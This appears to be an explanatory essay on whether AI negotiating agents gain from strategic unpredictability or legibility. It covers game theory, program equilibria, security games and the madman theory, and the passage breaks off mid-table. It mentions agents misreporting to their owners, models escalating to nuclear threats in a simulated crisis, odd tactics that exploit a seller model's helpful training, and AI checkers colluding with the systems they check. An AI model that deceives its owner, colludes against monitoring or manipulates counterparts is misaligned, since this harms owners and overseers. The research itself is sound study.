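# Whether strategic unpredictability rewards AI agents and penalises legible ones

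## What unpredictability and legibility mean between competing agents

Strategic unpredictability means keeping a rival unsure of one's next move in the hope of a better result. Poker players vary when they bluff, and some heads of government have tried to look as though they might do anything. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has explained part of this for decades. The subject has come up again with AI agents because software now bargains for people and firms, and its developers can make it easier or harder for rivals to read. If agents that rivals cannot read get better terms, buyers and developers have a commercial reason to prefer them, and transparent agents may be used less.

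Most of the agents in question run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for a system that repeatedly plans a step towards its task, acts through whatever tools it has and observes the outcome. Many such agents write code or do research within one organisation, but some already bargain. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits fixed in advance, and HappyRobot's agents haggle over freight rates by phone and email for firms such as DHL. Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). So far the other party is usually a person. One exception is a week-long trial described in Anthropic's *Project Deal*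 (2026), in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees with each other, without human sign-off, and struck 186 deals. Older kinds of automation have competed with each other for longer. Retailers' pricing software reacts to competitors' live prices many times a day, and bidding programs compete in advertising auctions that clear in milliseconds.

### A chain of four claims

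The argument that competition favours unreadable agents consists of four claims in a row.

1. Unpredictability gives an agent bargaining leverage, which is the power to get better terms by changing what the other side expects to happen if it refuses.
2. Leverage raises the agent's payoffs.
3. Higher payoffs lead to wider use of such agents.
4. Wider use of such agents drives out transparent ones.

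Any of these can fail while the others hold. Unpredictability gives no leverage if the other side does not notice it or takes it for noise. Leverage may not raise payoffs either, because people who cannot tell what a concession will get them may walk away. An agent that gets 20 per cent more from each deal but closes 30 per cent fewer deals ends up 16 per cent worse off.

A strategy with higher payoffs spreads only if somebody, or some training process, detects those payoffs and responds to them. Reid and colleagues list "adaptation pressures" among the risks of agents from different organisations meeting. Where populations of agents interact repeatedly and their rewards depend on the value they extract, these pressures favour the strategies that extract more, whether or not the agents' owners approve. Those conditions do not always hold. In Project Deal, for instance, people whose weaker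 agents got them worse prices did not seem to notice. Firms also buy software for reasons other than the prices it can get them, such as legal liability.

The claim about transparency depends more on institutions than on game theory. Unreadable and transparent agents could coexist in different lines of business. Large customers could refuse to deal with an agent that keeps no records. Or the same agent could be unreadable to its rivals but transparent to its owner, in which case its success would not drive out the kind of transparency that safety researchers mostly care about. The last two claims are about selection pressure, a tendency for people or training processes to copy, buy, reward or keep agents with some trait more often than agents without it.

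The argument holds only if all four claims are true, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 24 per cent chance.

### Three small games

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by switching alone. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* splits this into two conditions: each player's action is optimal given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Unpredictability affects the beliefs, so its value depends on how much a player's best response changes when its beliefs change. That value differs across the three standard games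 below. In each table, the first number is the payoff of the player on the left.

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins if the coins match, and Odd wins if they differ.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would have done better by switching. Suppose Even plays heads with probability *p*. Odd then expects 1 − 2*p* from heads and 2*p* − 1 from tails, and these are equal only when *p* is one half. If Even plays heads 60 per cent of the time, for example, Odd can play tails every time and gain 0.2 a round on average. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal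 probability. Even could announce those probabilities without losing anything, provided that Odd cannot predict which side Even will play next.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player a choice between cooperating and defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best response to either choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating. In a single round, unpredictability is useless to A because B does best by defecting whatever it believes about A. But if the two will meet again, with no known last round, B may have a reason to cooperate, though only if it expects A to reward cooperation and punish defection. A then gains from following a pattern that B can recognise.

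Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

There are two equilibria in fixed choices. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. B's best choice depends on how likely it thinks A is to go straight. If B puts that probability at *p*, it expects −*p* from swerving and 1 − 11*p* from going straight, so it should swerve as soon as *p* exceeds one in ten. A therefore only has to convince B that there is a fair chance A is mad. The "madman" idea of Cold War strategy suits this situation.

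However, in the same table, a driver gets the same result without any unpredictability if B knows for certain that the driver will go straight. And if both drivers try the trick and neither believes the other, each gets −10.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and most bargaining are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In the test market for AI agents in Huang, Payne and colleagues' *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, the seller values a coffee bean at $4 and the buyer values it at $8. Both gain from any price in between and lose that gain if talks collapse. They disagree only about which price in that range to settle on. Results about unpredictability in matching pennies therefore do not carry over to negotiation without further argument.

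### Five things called unpredictable

Advice to be "unpredictable" can mean different things because the word covers several kinds of behaviour, and evidence that one kind is valuable may not apply to another.

One kind of unpredictability is a random choice made under a known rule, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. An AI agent that guards two servers might toss a virtual coin each night to decide which one to inspect. An intruder could read all of the agent's code and still not know which server it will inspect that night. The agent is still legible in an important sense, because anyone with the code and the logs can check that it follows its rule.

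A hidden rule or aim is almost the reverse, because the agent may behave with complete regularity while others cannot see what drives it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has language-model agents haggle when one or both do not know the other's reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. In one version, the seller knows the buyer's limit, while the buyer knows only a range in which the seller's limit lies. The seller does not have to act randomly for the buyer to lack this information. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of work on how observers interpret a planning agent, describes a more extreme case. The survey's "secure" planning algorithm produces the same observable behaviour whichever of several goals it has, so an adversary who reruns it learns nothing about the real one. Such an agent is opaque, meaning that others cannot see its rule,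 aims and reasoning, however repetitive its behaviour.

People also call a rival unpredictable when they mean that it seems indifferent to harm to itself. Such a rival may be easy to predict, since everyone expects it to carry out threats that would hurt it too. A leader has a madness reputation when many people believe this about them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, wrote in its private reasoning that it was projecting "an image of unpredictable bravado" over cool calculation.

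An agent's words can also differ from its acts. In Payne's simulation, each model chooses a public signal and a private action every turn, and the two need not match. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 signalled nuclear posturing and then chose to threaten strategic nuclear strikes. If an agent always does somewhat more than it announces, rivals can learn to allow for the difference. The agent is erratic only when its words and acts fit no stable rule that others can learn.

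The last kind is behaviour so unusual that the other side has no learned response to it. Huang and colleagues generated thousands of odd bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles and gave them to a buyer's agent. In one, the buyer pleaded that it could not pay more than $3 a bean because its wallet software had a "vanishing gradient", a fault that arises in training neural networks. The researchers hypothesise that when such tactics work, it is because the seller's safety training included nothing similar, and a model trained to be helpful goes along with the story. If that is right, the advantage depends on the opponent as well as the tactic. It should shrink once developers train sellers on such stories, whereas no training would help an opponent predict a fair coin toss in matching pennies.

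These kinds can occur together, as some did in Payne's games, but they need different tests. A finding that models gain from concealing their reservation price supports opacity, but does not show that an erratic agent would gain anything.

### Legible to whom

In robotics research, "legibility" has a narrow meaning. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) attributes the term to Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who introduced it in 2013 as the ability of a behaviour to reveal its objective. The observer considers a set of goals the robot might have, and a legible robot moves to maximise the probability the observer assigns to the true one. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish this from predictability, which concerns the plan when the goal is already known. For example, a robot that might be heading for any of three doors is legible if its first step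 makes sense for only one of them. If everyone already knows which door it is heading for, it can still be unpredictable because several equally short paths lead there.

For agents that negotiate in words, a broader sense of legibility is more useful. In this sense, an agent is legible if others can predict or check its behaviour because they can see its rule, its reasoning or a reliable record. Chakraborti and colleagues treat hiding a goal as the inverse of the legibility problem. An agent hiding its goal tries to leave the observer with as many candidate goals as possible instead of as few. Both problems are defined relative to a particular observer, and an agent has more than one.

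In business, an agent is normally opaque to its rivals, the parties it competes or bargains against. Reid and colleagues note that when agents from two organisations meet, neither side can inspect the other agent's design, configuration or internal state, and by default neither organisation shares its logs.

Partners need to read an agent to work with it. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) reports that teams were more efficient when their agents could act legibly. In a mixed-motive game, a rival is also partly a partner. A seller has to understand a buyer well enough to find a price that suits both. A party under threat needs assurance that giving in will end the pressure, which it cannot easily get from an agent it cannot read. Commitment, in which an agent binds its own future behaviour, also works only if others can see and believe it.

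An agent's overseer, meaning the developer, user or regulator who needs to understand it, can see more than its rivals do. The instructions in *Used Car Salesbots?* require each agent to write a few sentences about its bargaining strategy, which the other agent never receives. If those sentences are accurate, the agent is legible to the experimenter but opaque to its opponent.

An agent's reports to its user may still be inaccurate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) checks negotiating agents for this failure by comparing their claims with the record of what the parties said and looking for important alternatives that the agents left out of their reports. An agent trained to mislead the other side might also mislead its owner, and then the secrecy towards rivals that competition rewards would harm the owner too. Regulators are in a harder position than owners even when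 the agent is honest, because they are outside the firm, which may fear that anything it shows them will reach a competitor.

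## What theory says about hiding moves and revealing rules

In matching pennies, the larger a player's bias, the more they lose to an opponent who knows about it. If Even plays heads 70 per cent of the time, Odd can play tails every round, win seven rounds in ten and gain 0.4 a round on average, twice what Odd could gain from a 60 per cent bias. For any known probability *p* of heads, Even's average loss to a best response is the absolute difference between *p* and 1 − *p*. This is zero only when Even plays heads and tails equally often, so Even can safely publish that mix.

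The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a safe mix of this sort. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, states this result, the minimax theorem, as an equality:

max over *x* of min over *b* of *u*(*x*, *b*) = min over *y* of max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *y*)

Here *u* is player 1's payoff, *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies, and *a* and *b* are single moves. On the left, player 1 picks a mix as though player 2 will learn it and reply with the most damaging move. On the right, player 2 reveals its mix first. Both sides equal the value of the game, so neither player loses anything by publishing an optimal mix. But a player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to an alert opponent, while one who commits to playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average.

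The safe mix is purely defensive, though. Even's fair coin earns zero on average against both a brilliant opponent and one who always plays tails, whom Even could beat every round. The minimax theorem is probably the best argument for being unpredictable, but it gives no reason to expect more than the value of the game.

### What has to stay hidden

A published mix is safe only while the draw stays secret. The agent that guards two servers by tossing a virtual coin must hide its random numbers from intruders, but it doesn't have to hide its code. Software often computes those numbers from a starting number called a seed. When it does, the agent has to keep only the seed secret, because anyone who has both the program and the seed can compute the same numbers.

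*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) analyses a larger case, in which a defender can monitor only some of the links in a network. Before each attack, the defender randomly draws a set of links to monitor. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw, and picks a route. If the attacker could also see which links were monitored, randomising would gain the defender nothing. The defender's expected result would be an average of the results from fixed sets of links, which cannot be better than the best of those results.

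### When publishing the rule pays

In a zero-sum game, publishing the right rule costs nothing and gains nothing against a capable opponent. In other games it can bring a profit. Conitzer's example has these payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row earns one more by playing up than by playing down, whatever Column does. Column can see this, so it expects up and chooses left, and each gets 1. Row would much prefer Column to choose right, but Column will do that only if it thinks down is at least as likely as up.

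If Row can bind itself to down and Column sees this before moving, Column chooses right and Row gets 2. Row can do better by binding itself to a mix of 49 per cent up and 51 per cent down. Column then expects 0.51 from right and 0.49 from left, so it still chooses right, and Row earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the mix approaches an even split, Row's payoff approaches 2.5.

Both the published rule and the hidden draw contribute to that result. If Column cannot see the rule, Row's payoff falls back to 1. If Column also sees the draw, it answers up with left and down with right, and an even mix earns Row only 1.5, less than it would get by committing to down. A non-binding promise does not work either, because Row would gain by breaking it and Column knows that.

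Row has therefore gained bargaining leverage by making itself more legible. Part of that gain comes at Column's expense, since Column's payoff falls from 1 to about a half. Commitment does not hurt the responding player in every game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) works out exactly when, in games where each player has two moves, the responding player ends up worse off than in any equilibrium without commitment.

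The general result comes from *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), which compares an ordinary game with a version in which a leader commits to a mix of moves and a follower sees that mix and plays a best response. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as in the ordinary game. This is because the leader can publish its own part of any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Every move the follower was using in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the leader can get at least what it got before, provided the follower settles any ties in the leader's favour. The leader may also find a better mix to publish.

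The conditions for this result are demanding. The leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must see the commitment before moving and respond sensibly to it. The condition about ties also matters, because at an exactly even mix in the game above, Column is indifferent between left and right, and if it chooses left, Row gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this fragility is normal for mixed commitments. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a single move, which avoids this problem, or a mix that leaves the follower another best response that hurts the leader.

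Row can protect itself by shifting the mix slightly, for example to 49 and 51 per cent. But if the follower then makes a mistake that lowers its own payoff by 0.02, Row's payoff falls by 2. An agent that publishes a finely tuned mix is relying on its opponent's competence, which seems risky when the opponent is somebody else's software. Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because when the follower is indifferent between moves, the leader's payoff is the same whichever one the follower chooses.

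### Published randomness at airports

Security agencies have applied this theory. From August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and canine patrols. According to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, the program treats scheduling as a leader-follower game in which the police are unsure what type of adversary they face. The police could override the schedule for local reasons.

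The software finds the mix that does best against an attacker who has studied the probabilities. It weights the targets, so the mix is random but not uniform. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes how the software's developers obtained the weights by asking airport safety experts what an attacker would gain and the defender would lose at each terminal. Air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers later got related systems.

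Milind Tambe, one of ARMOR's developers, said in the trade-site article *Police behaving predictably* that the airport had just been mixing things up before, which is not the same as true randomisation. He also doubted that a stolen copy of the software would help terrorists, even with all its inputs, because they would still have to guess the outcome of something he compared to rolling 50 dice.

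*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines which patrol schedule a defender should use when it does not know whether the attacker is watching. In a broad class of security games, the defender can plan for a watching attacker and lose nothing if the attacker is not watching. As Conitzer summarises the result, if a patrol that can cover some set of targets can also cover any part of that set, then every schedule that is optimal against a watching attacker is also an equilibrium schedule against one who sees nothing.

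It is harder to tell whether ARMOR deterred anyone, because attacks on airports are rare, as *AI for Social Impact* acknowledges. The deployments show that organisations will accept published randomness as a working policy, but they are weak evidence of how much those organisations gained from it.

A leader also has to convince the follower that it is using a particular mix of moves, and a single move is poor evidence of a probability. The follower would need to watch about a hundred rounds to tell a 50 per cent mix from a 60 per cent one with reasonable confidence. A software agent could instead, at least in principle, show its code.

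### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), language models write such programs. Their paper, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gives the standard definition of a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could get a better payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

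The simplest program that uses this is CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A's choice affects B's move because B's program responds to the code A submits, which cannot happen in the ordinary single-round game.

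CliqueBot is brittle because two firms' agents will defect on each other even if their programs differ only in the name of one variable. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell analysed in 2022, deals with this by checking what the opponent will do instead of whether its code matches. It searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

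No opponent can exploit such a program. Its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so DupocBot cooperates only when the opponent will cooperate too. An opponent that defects against it gets a payoff of 1, never 5.

What happens when DupocBot meets another DupocBot is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. One might expect both searches to fail. They succeed, by way of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set out the argument in a version that keeps track of the lengths of proofs:

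1. Call the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" *S*.
2. If *S* has a proof of at most *k* symbols, the search will find it, the program will cooperate, and *S* will be true. The proof system can itself prove this conditional statement, because it follows from the program's code.
3. Löb's theorem, in its bounded form, covers exactly this situation. If the system can prove that a proof of *S* within *k* symbols would make *S* true, then such a proof exists, for every *k* above some threshold.
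4. So *S* has a proof within the limit. Each copy finds it, and both cooperate.

A player facing DupocBot can therefore do no better than cooperate, and a pair of DupocBots is a program equilibrium. The two cooperate in a single round, without the repeated interaction that building a reputation requires.

No commercial agent works like this. Even for toy programs, the search for a proof is finite but impractically slow, and Duclaux and colleagues used the proof-checking software Lean to prove how each pair of programs would behave instead of running them. A rival also couldn't reason about a large language model exactly, as it can about a ten-line program, and would at best learn something about how the model tends to behave.

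### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues therefore extend the theory to agents that can only partly read each other. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. At one extreme, the belief assigns probability 1 to the true opponent, and at the other, it is the same whoever the opponent is.

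Each program works out what it would do against every candidate on the list, then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a "caution" level. With caution at 0.8, DupocBot needs to assign at least 80 per cent probability to opponents it can prove would cooperate with it. It is no longer immune to exploitation, because the actual opponent may be one of the remaining candidates.

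The simulations run eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2 and mutual defection gives each 0; when only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Four others simulate how the opponent treats test programs; TitForTatBot, for example, copies whatever the opponent would do to CooperateBot. The last two search for proofs. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect.

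The researchers generated beliefs that put more weight on programs resembling the true opponent. They judged resemblance either by whether two programs act alike against most of the eight ("behavioural" signals) or by the structure of their code ("syntactic" signals). For both kinds, they measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so at a transparency of 0.48 a program learns about 1.4 bits on average.

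They then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at several levels of caution, and asked two things at each point. One was which equilibria exist. The other was which equilibrium a population would reach under replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. If program *i* has share *x*ᵢ of the population, its share changes at the rate

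*x*ᵢ × (payoff of *i* − average payoff in the population).

So if a program has a 10 per cent share and earns 2 where the average is 1, its share starts out growing by 10 percentage points per unit of time. Nobody in the model plans or learns. The researchers started the model from 1,000 randomly drawn populations.

Under full transparency, the game has three groups of equilibria. In one, everybody cooperates and earns 2. In another, both sides cooperate in 11 out of 18 meetings and earn 1.5. In the last, everybody defects and earns 0, as in the ordinary game. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one of them, but it was the only survivor in just eight. In 955 it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which do just as well once the exploiters are gone.

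Under partial transparency, cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is possible.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
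|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every population ended up cooperating, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, populations cycled without settling, and both sides cooperated in roughly a fifth of meetings. Programs that require more evidence before cooperating need more transparency, and those that require certainty need complete transparency.

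The sharpness of the thresholds probably depends heavily on the set-up, which has eight hand-picked programs and one caution level for all of them. The main results also assume an answer to an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs, which determines how DupocBot behaves towards two of the other programs. If the other answer is right, 95.9 per cent of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency. Partial transparency still brings cooperation at high levels, but there is no longer a single threshold for each level of caution.

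The simulations have a more serious limitation as evidence on whether competition favours opaque agents. The environment sets transparency, so every program is equally readable and none can make itself less so. The simulations show that populations do better when all agents can read each other, but a lone opaque agent could do better still.

One of the paper's theorems comes closer to that case. It concerns a player with "undetectable deviations", meaning that for any program the player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent and makes whatever move the player likes. In any equilibrium without randomising, such a player must respond optimally to the opponent's actual move, just as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means defecting, and the opponent, who can always submit DefectBot, will then defect too. One unreadable player is therefore enough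 to produce mutual defection, even if the other is fully readable. With the payoffs of the first Prisoner's Dilemma, the unreadable player gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would give.

This result applies to a single meeting in which the opponent has no other basis for predicting the agent's behaviour. A track record or an enforceable contract could partly replace readable code. Still, in a game of this kind, an opaque agent can end up with worse terms.

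An overseer may not want the agents to cooperate with each other, which is why Duclaux and colleagues chose the subject. Some safety schemes have one AI system check another's work, and cooperation there would mean that the checker covers for the system it is checking. Given the paper's results, developers who run such schemes may want to limit what the two systems can learn about each other while making sure that they can still read both themselves.

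### Exploited readers and rival commitments

An agent does not benefit from being readable if others can see that it is exploitable. CooperateBot is as transparent as a program can be, and three of the other seven programs in the library defect against it, scoring 3 while it scores −1. In the simulations, it survives only among programs that would cooperate anyway.

CupodBot reads its opponent's code and still loses to DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled this matchup, which had been an open problem. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, and the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates because it fails to prove that DupocBot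 will defect. Both programs have full access to each other's code and the same powers of proof, and they differ only in what they do when they cannot prove anything.

A readable agent can also become a target. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everybody except DupocBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. DefectBot earns 3 from that troll, while DupocBot earns nothing purely because others can recognise it. The effect was small here, but someone might profit from aiming a troll at a real firm's agent.

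Chicken raises a different difficulty, because both of its equilibria in fixed moves survive when players submit programs. In each, one program always goes straight and the other always swerves. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in fixed moves survives, since neither player can gain by switching programs if both programs ignore their input and play the equilibrium moves.

Suppose one driver submits a program that reads the opponent's code, predicts its move and plays the best response. The other submits a program that goes straight whatever it reads. The first program predicts that going straight would cause a crash, so it swerves. Under the payoffs in the earlier table, it gets −1 and the second program gets +1. The second program wins because its opponent can predict that it will not swerve, and in this sense it is the more legible of the two. Some threats rely on the same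 advantage, but they also raise the problem of whether the opponent will believe them.

A reader can be built to resist by swerving when it meets an exact copy of itself and going straight against anything else, which applies CliqueBot's rule to Chicken. Two copies both swerve and get 0. Anyone who switches to another program faces an opponent going straight and gets −1 at best, so this too is a program equilibrium. But the program deters only opponents who read it before choosing their own. If the other side has already committed to a program that always goes straight, both crash and get −10.

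Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. Suppose each can either commit early to going straight or wait and adapt, and that both swerve if both wait. The payoffs are then those of Chicken again, so the ability to read programs moves the contest to the earlier choice of whether to commit, without resolving it.

How often the rush to commit ends in a crash depends on the crash payoff. If that payoff is −10, the one-in-ten threshold from the original game also applies here. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each commits early a tenth of the time, they crash once in a hundred meetings, and each loses 0.1 on average, compared with 0 if both had always waited. Replicator dynamics produce the same mixture, as always-straight programs spread until they make up a tenth of the population.

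More generally, if each side loses *c* in a crash, where *c* is more than 1, each commits early with probability 1/*c*. If *c* is 2, each commits early half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their meetings and each loses an average of 0.5 per meeting. The less the sides lose from a breakdown, the more often they will risk one, and a failed negotiation over freight rates usually costs them little.

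## What theory says about threats and apparent madness

A program that always goes straight in Chicken cannot swerve, so an opponent that has read its code has no reason to doubt it. Most threats are easier to doubt, because the person who makes one decides later whether to carry it out, and doing so usually hurts both sides. A buyer who threatens to walk away from a good deal may return the next day, and a government that threatens nuclear war over one city would probably not survive the war either. A target that sees this can ignore the threat, and the theory of apparent madness began as an answer to that problem.

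### From Machiavelli to the Lowell Lectures

*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) begins its history of the idea with Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness". Machiavelli's example was Lucius Junius Brutus, who played the fool at the court of Rome's last king until he could lead a revolt. Brutus was opaque because he hid his aims, but he wanted to look harmless and threatened nobody.

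The modern version comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In March 1959 he gave a series of public lectures in Boston for the Lowell Institute. The *Decision Theory* page of his website gives the series title as "The Art of Coercion: A Study of Threats in Economic Conflict and War". In one lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Punishing would also hurt the threatener, which makes the threat implausible. Ellsberg suggested four remedies. The threatener can commit himself, either by binding himself irrevocably or by putting up a forfeit; he can leave the victim unsure what would be rational; or he can appear irrational.

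In "The Political Uses of Madness", another lecture in the series, Ellsberg argued that when war is very costly, a blackmailer who threatens it does better if he is "convincingly mad". McManus points out that Ellsberg meant two different things by this. The blackmailer may seem unpredictable, so that others think him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he may be perfectly predictable and rational but have payoffs that others would not expect, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. Ellsberg thought Adolf Hitler relied on unpredictability when he remilitarised the Rhineland and on abnormal payoffs when he demanded the Sudetenland.

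The economist Thomas Schelling then argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. In a later book he gave the examples of anarchist fanatics and mental patients, whose threats to harm themselves are credible enough to make others comply. Unlike Ellsberg, he did not define madness or distinguish kinds of it.

Neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended the tactic to a president. Ellsberg wrote to the *Harvard Crimson* in 1959 to correct its report of one of his lectures. He said that all six lectures analysed threats in the abstract and that he had drawn no policy implications for the Berlin crisis. Decades later he told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. Schelling was explaining why some threats work, and much of his book concerns commitments that a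 sane party can make. Richard Nixon coined the name "Madman Theory", but as far as Ellsberg knew, Nixon did not get the theory from him.

### Critical risk

Ellsberg measured how believable a threat has to be by the victim's critical risk, the chance of punishment above which the victim would rather give in than resist. Suppose that complying costs the victim *c*, that punishment costs it *L*, and that the threatener punishes resistance with probability *p*. Resisting then costs *pL* on average, so the victim should comply when *pL* exceeds *c*, or in other words when

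*p* > *c*/*L*.

The ratio *c*/*L* is the critical risk, as is the one-in-ten threshold at which a driver should swerve in Chicken. If the target would lose 30 by complying and 100 by being punished, the threat works only if the target thinks it at least 30 per cent likely to be carried out. If punishment would mean losing 3,000, 1 per cent is enough, which is why Ellsberg thought that a blackmailer with thermonuclear weapons could achieve a lot with a slight reputation for madness. The same reputation would help a buyer's software much less, since a supplier rarely stands to lose a hundred times as much from a failed deal as from granting the discount.

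A threatener can make its threat more believable, or it can lower the critical risk by asking for less or threatening something worse. But threatening something worse often backfires, because the more a punishment would hurt both sides, the less likely the threatener is to inflict it.

Ellsberg applied the idea to real crises in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970). In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union could remove its missiles without endangering its own regime, and American forces could have destroyed them anyway, so the Soviet Union's critical risk was low. A week of military moves and American public support also made the ultimatum highly believable. North Vietnam's leaders saw the war in the South as vital, so their critical risk was far higher. They also had good reason to doubt that the American public would support a long war. The Johnson administration's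 threats in 1964 were vague about what it wanted, what it would do and how likely it was to do it. Ellsberg counted this vagueness among the reasons coercion failed.

By then he doubted that such models could guide policy at all. He wrote that analysts presented conflicts as duels between the President and a single personal enemy, and left out the politics within each government. He also wrote that they greatly overestimated how clearly one side could signal to the other. Anyone who hopes to gain by looking mad depends on such signals being clear.

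### What happens to a target that gives in

The critical-risk formula assumes that compliance brings safety. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, quotes Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't". The threat gives an intruder no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way.

To allow for this, let *q* be the chance that the threatener punishes the target even after it complies. Refusing costs the target *pL* on average, and complying costs it *c* + *qL*. It should therefore comply only if

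(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

The table applies this condition to three threateners who make the same demand, with *c* = 30 and *L* = 100. The figures are hypothetical.

| Threatener | *p* | *q* | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of complying | Target's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| Fanatical about a single issue | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 35 | Comply |
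| Erratic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 70 | Refuse |

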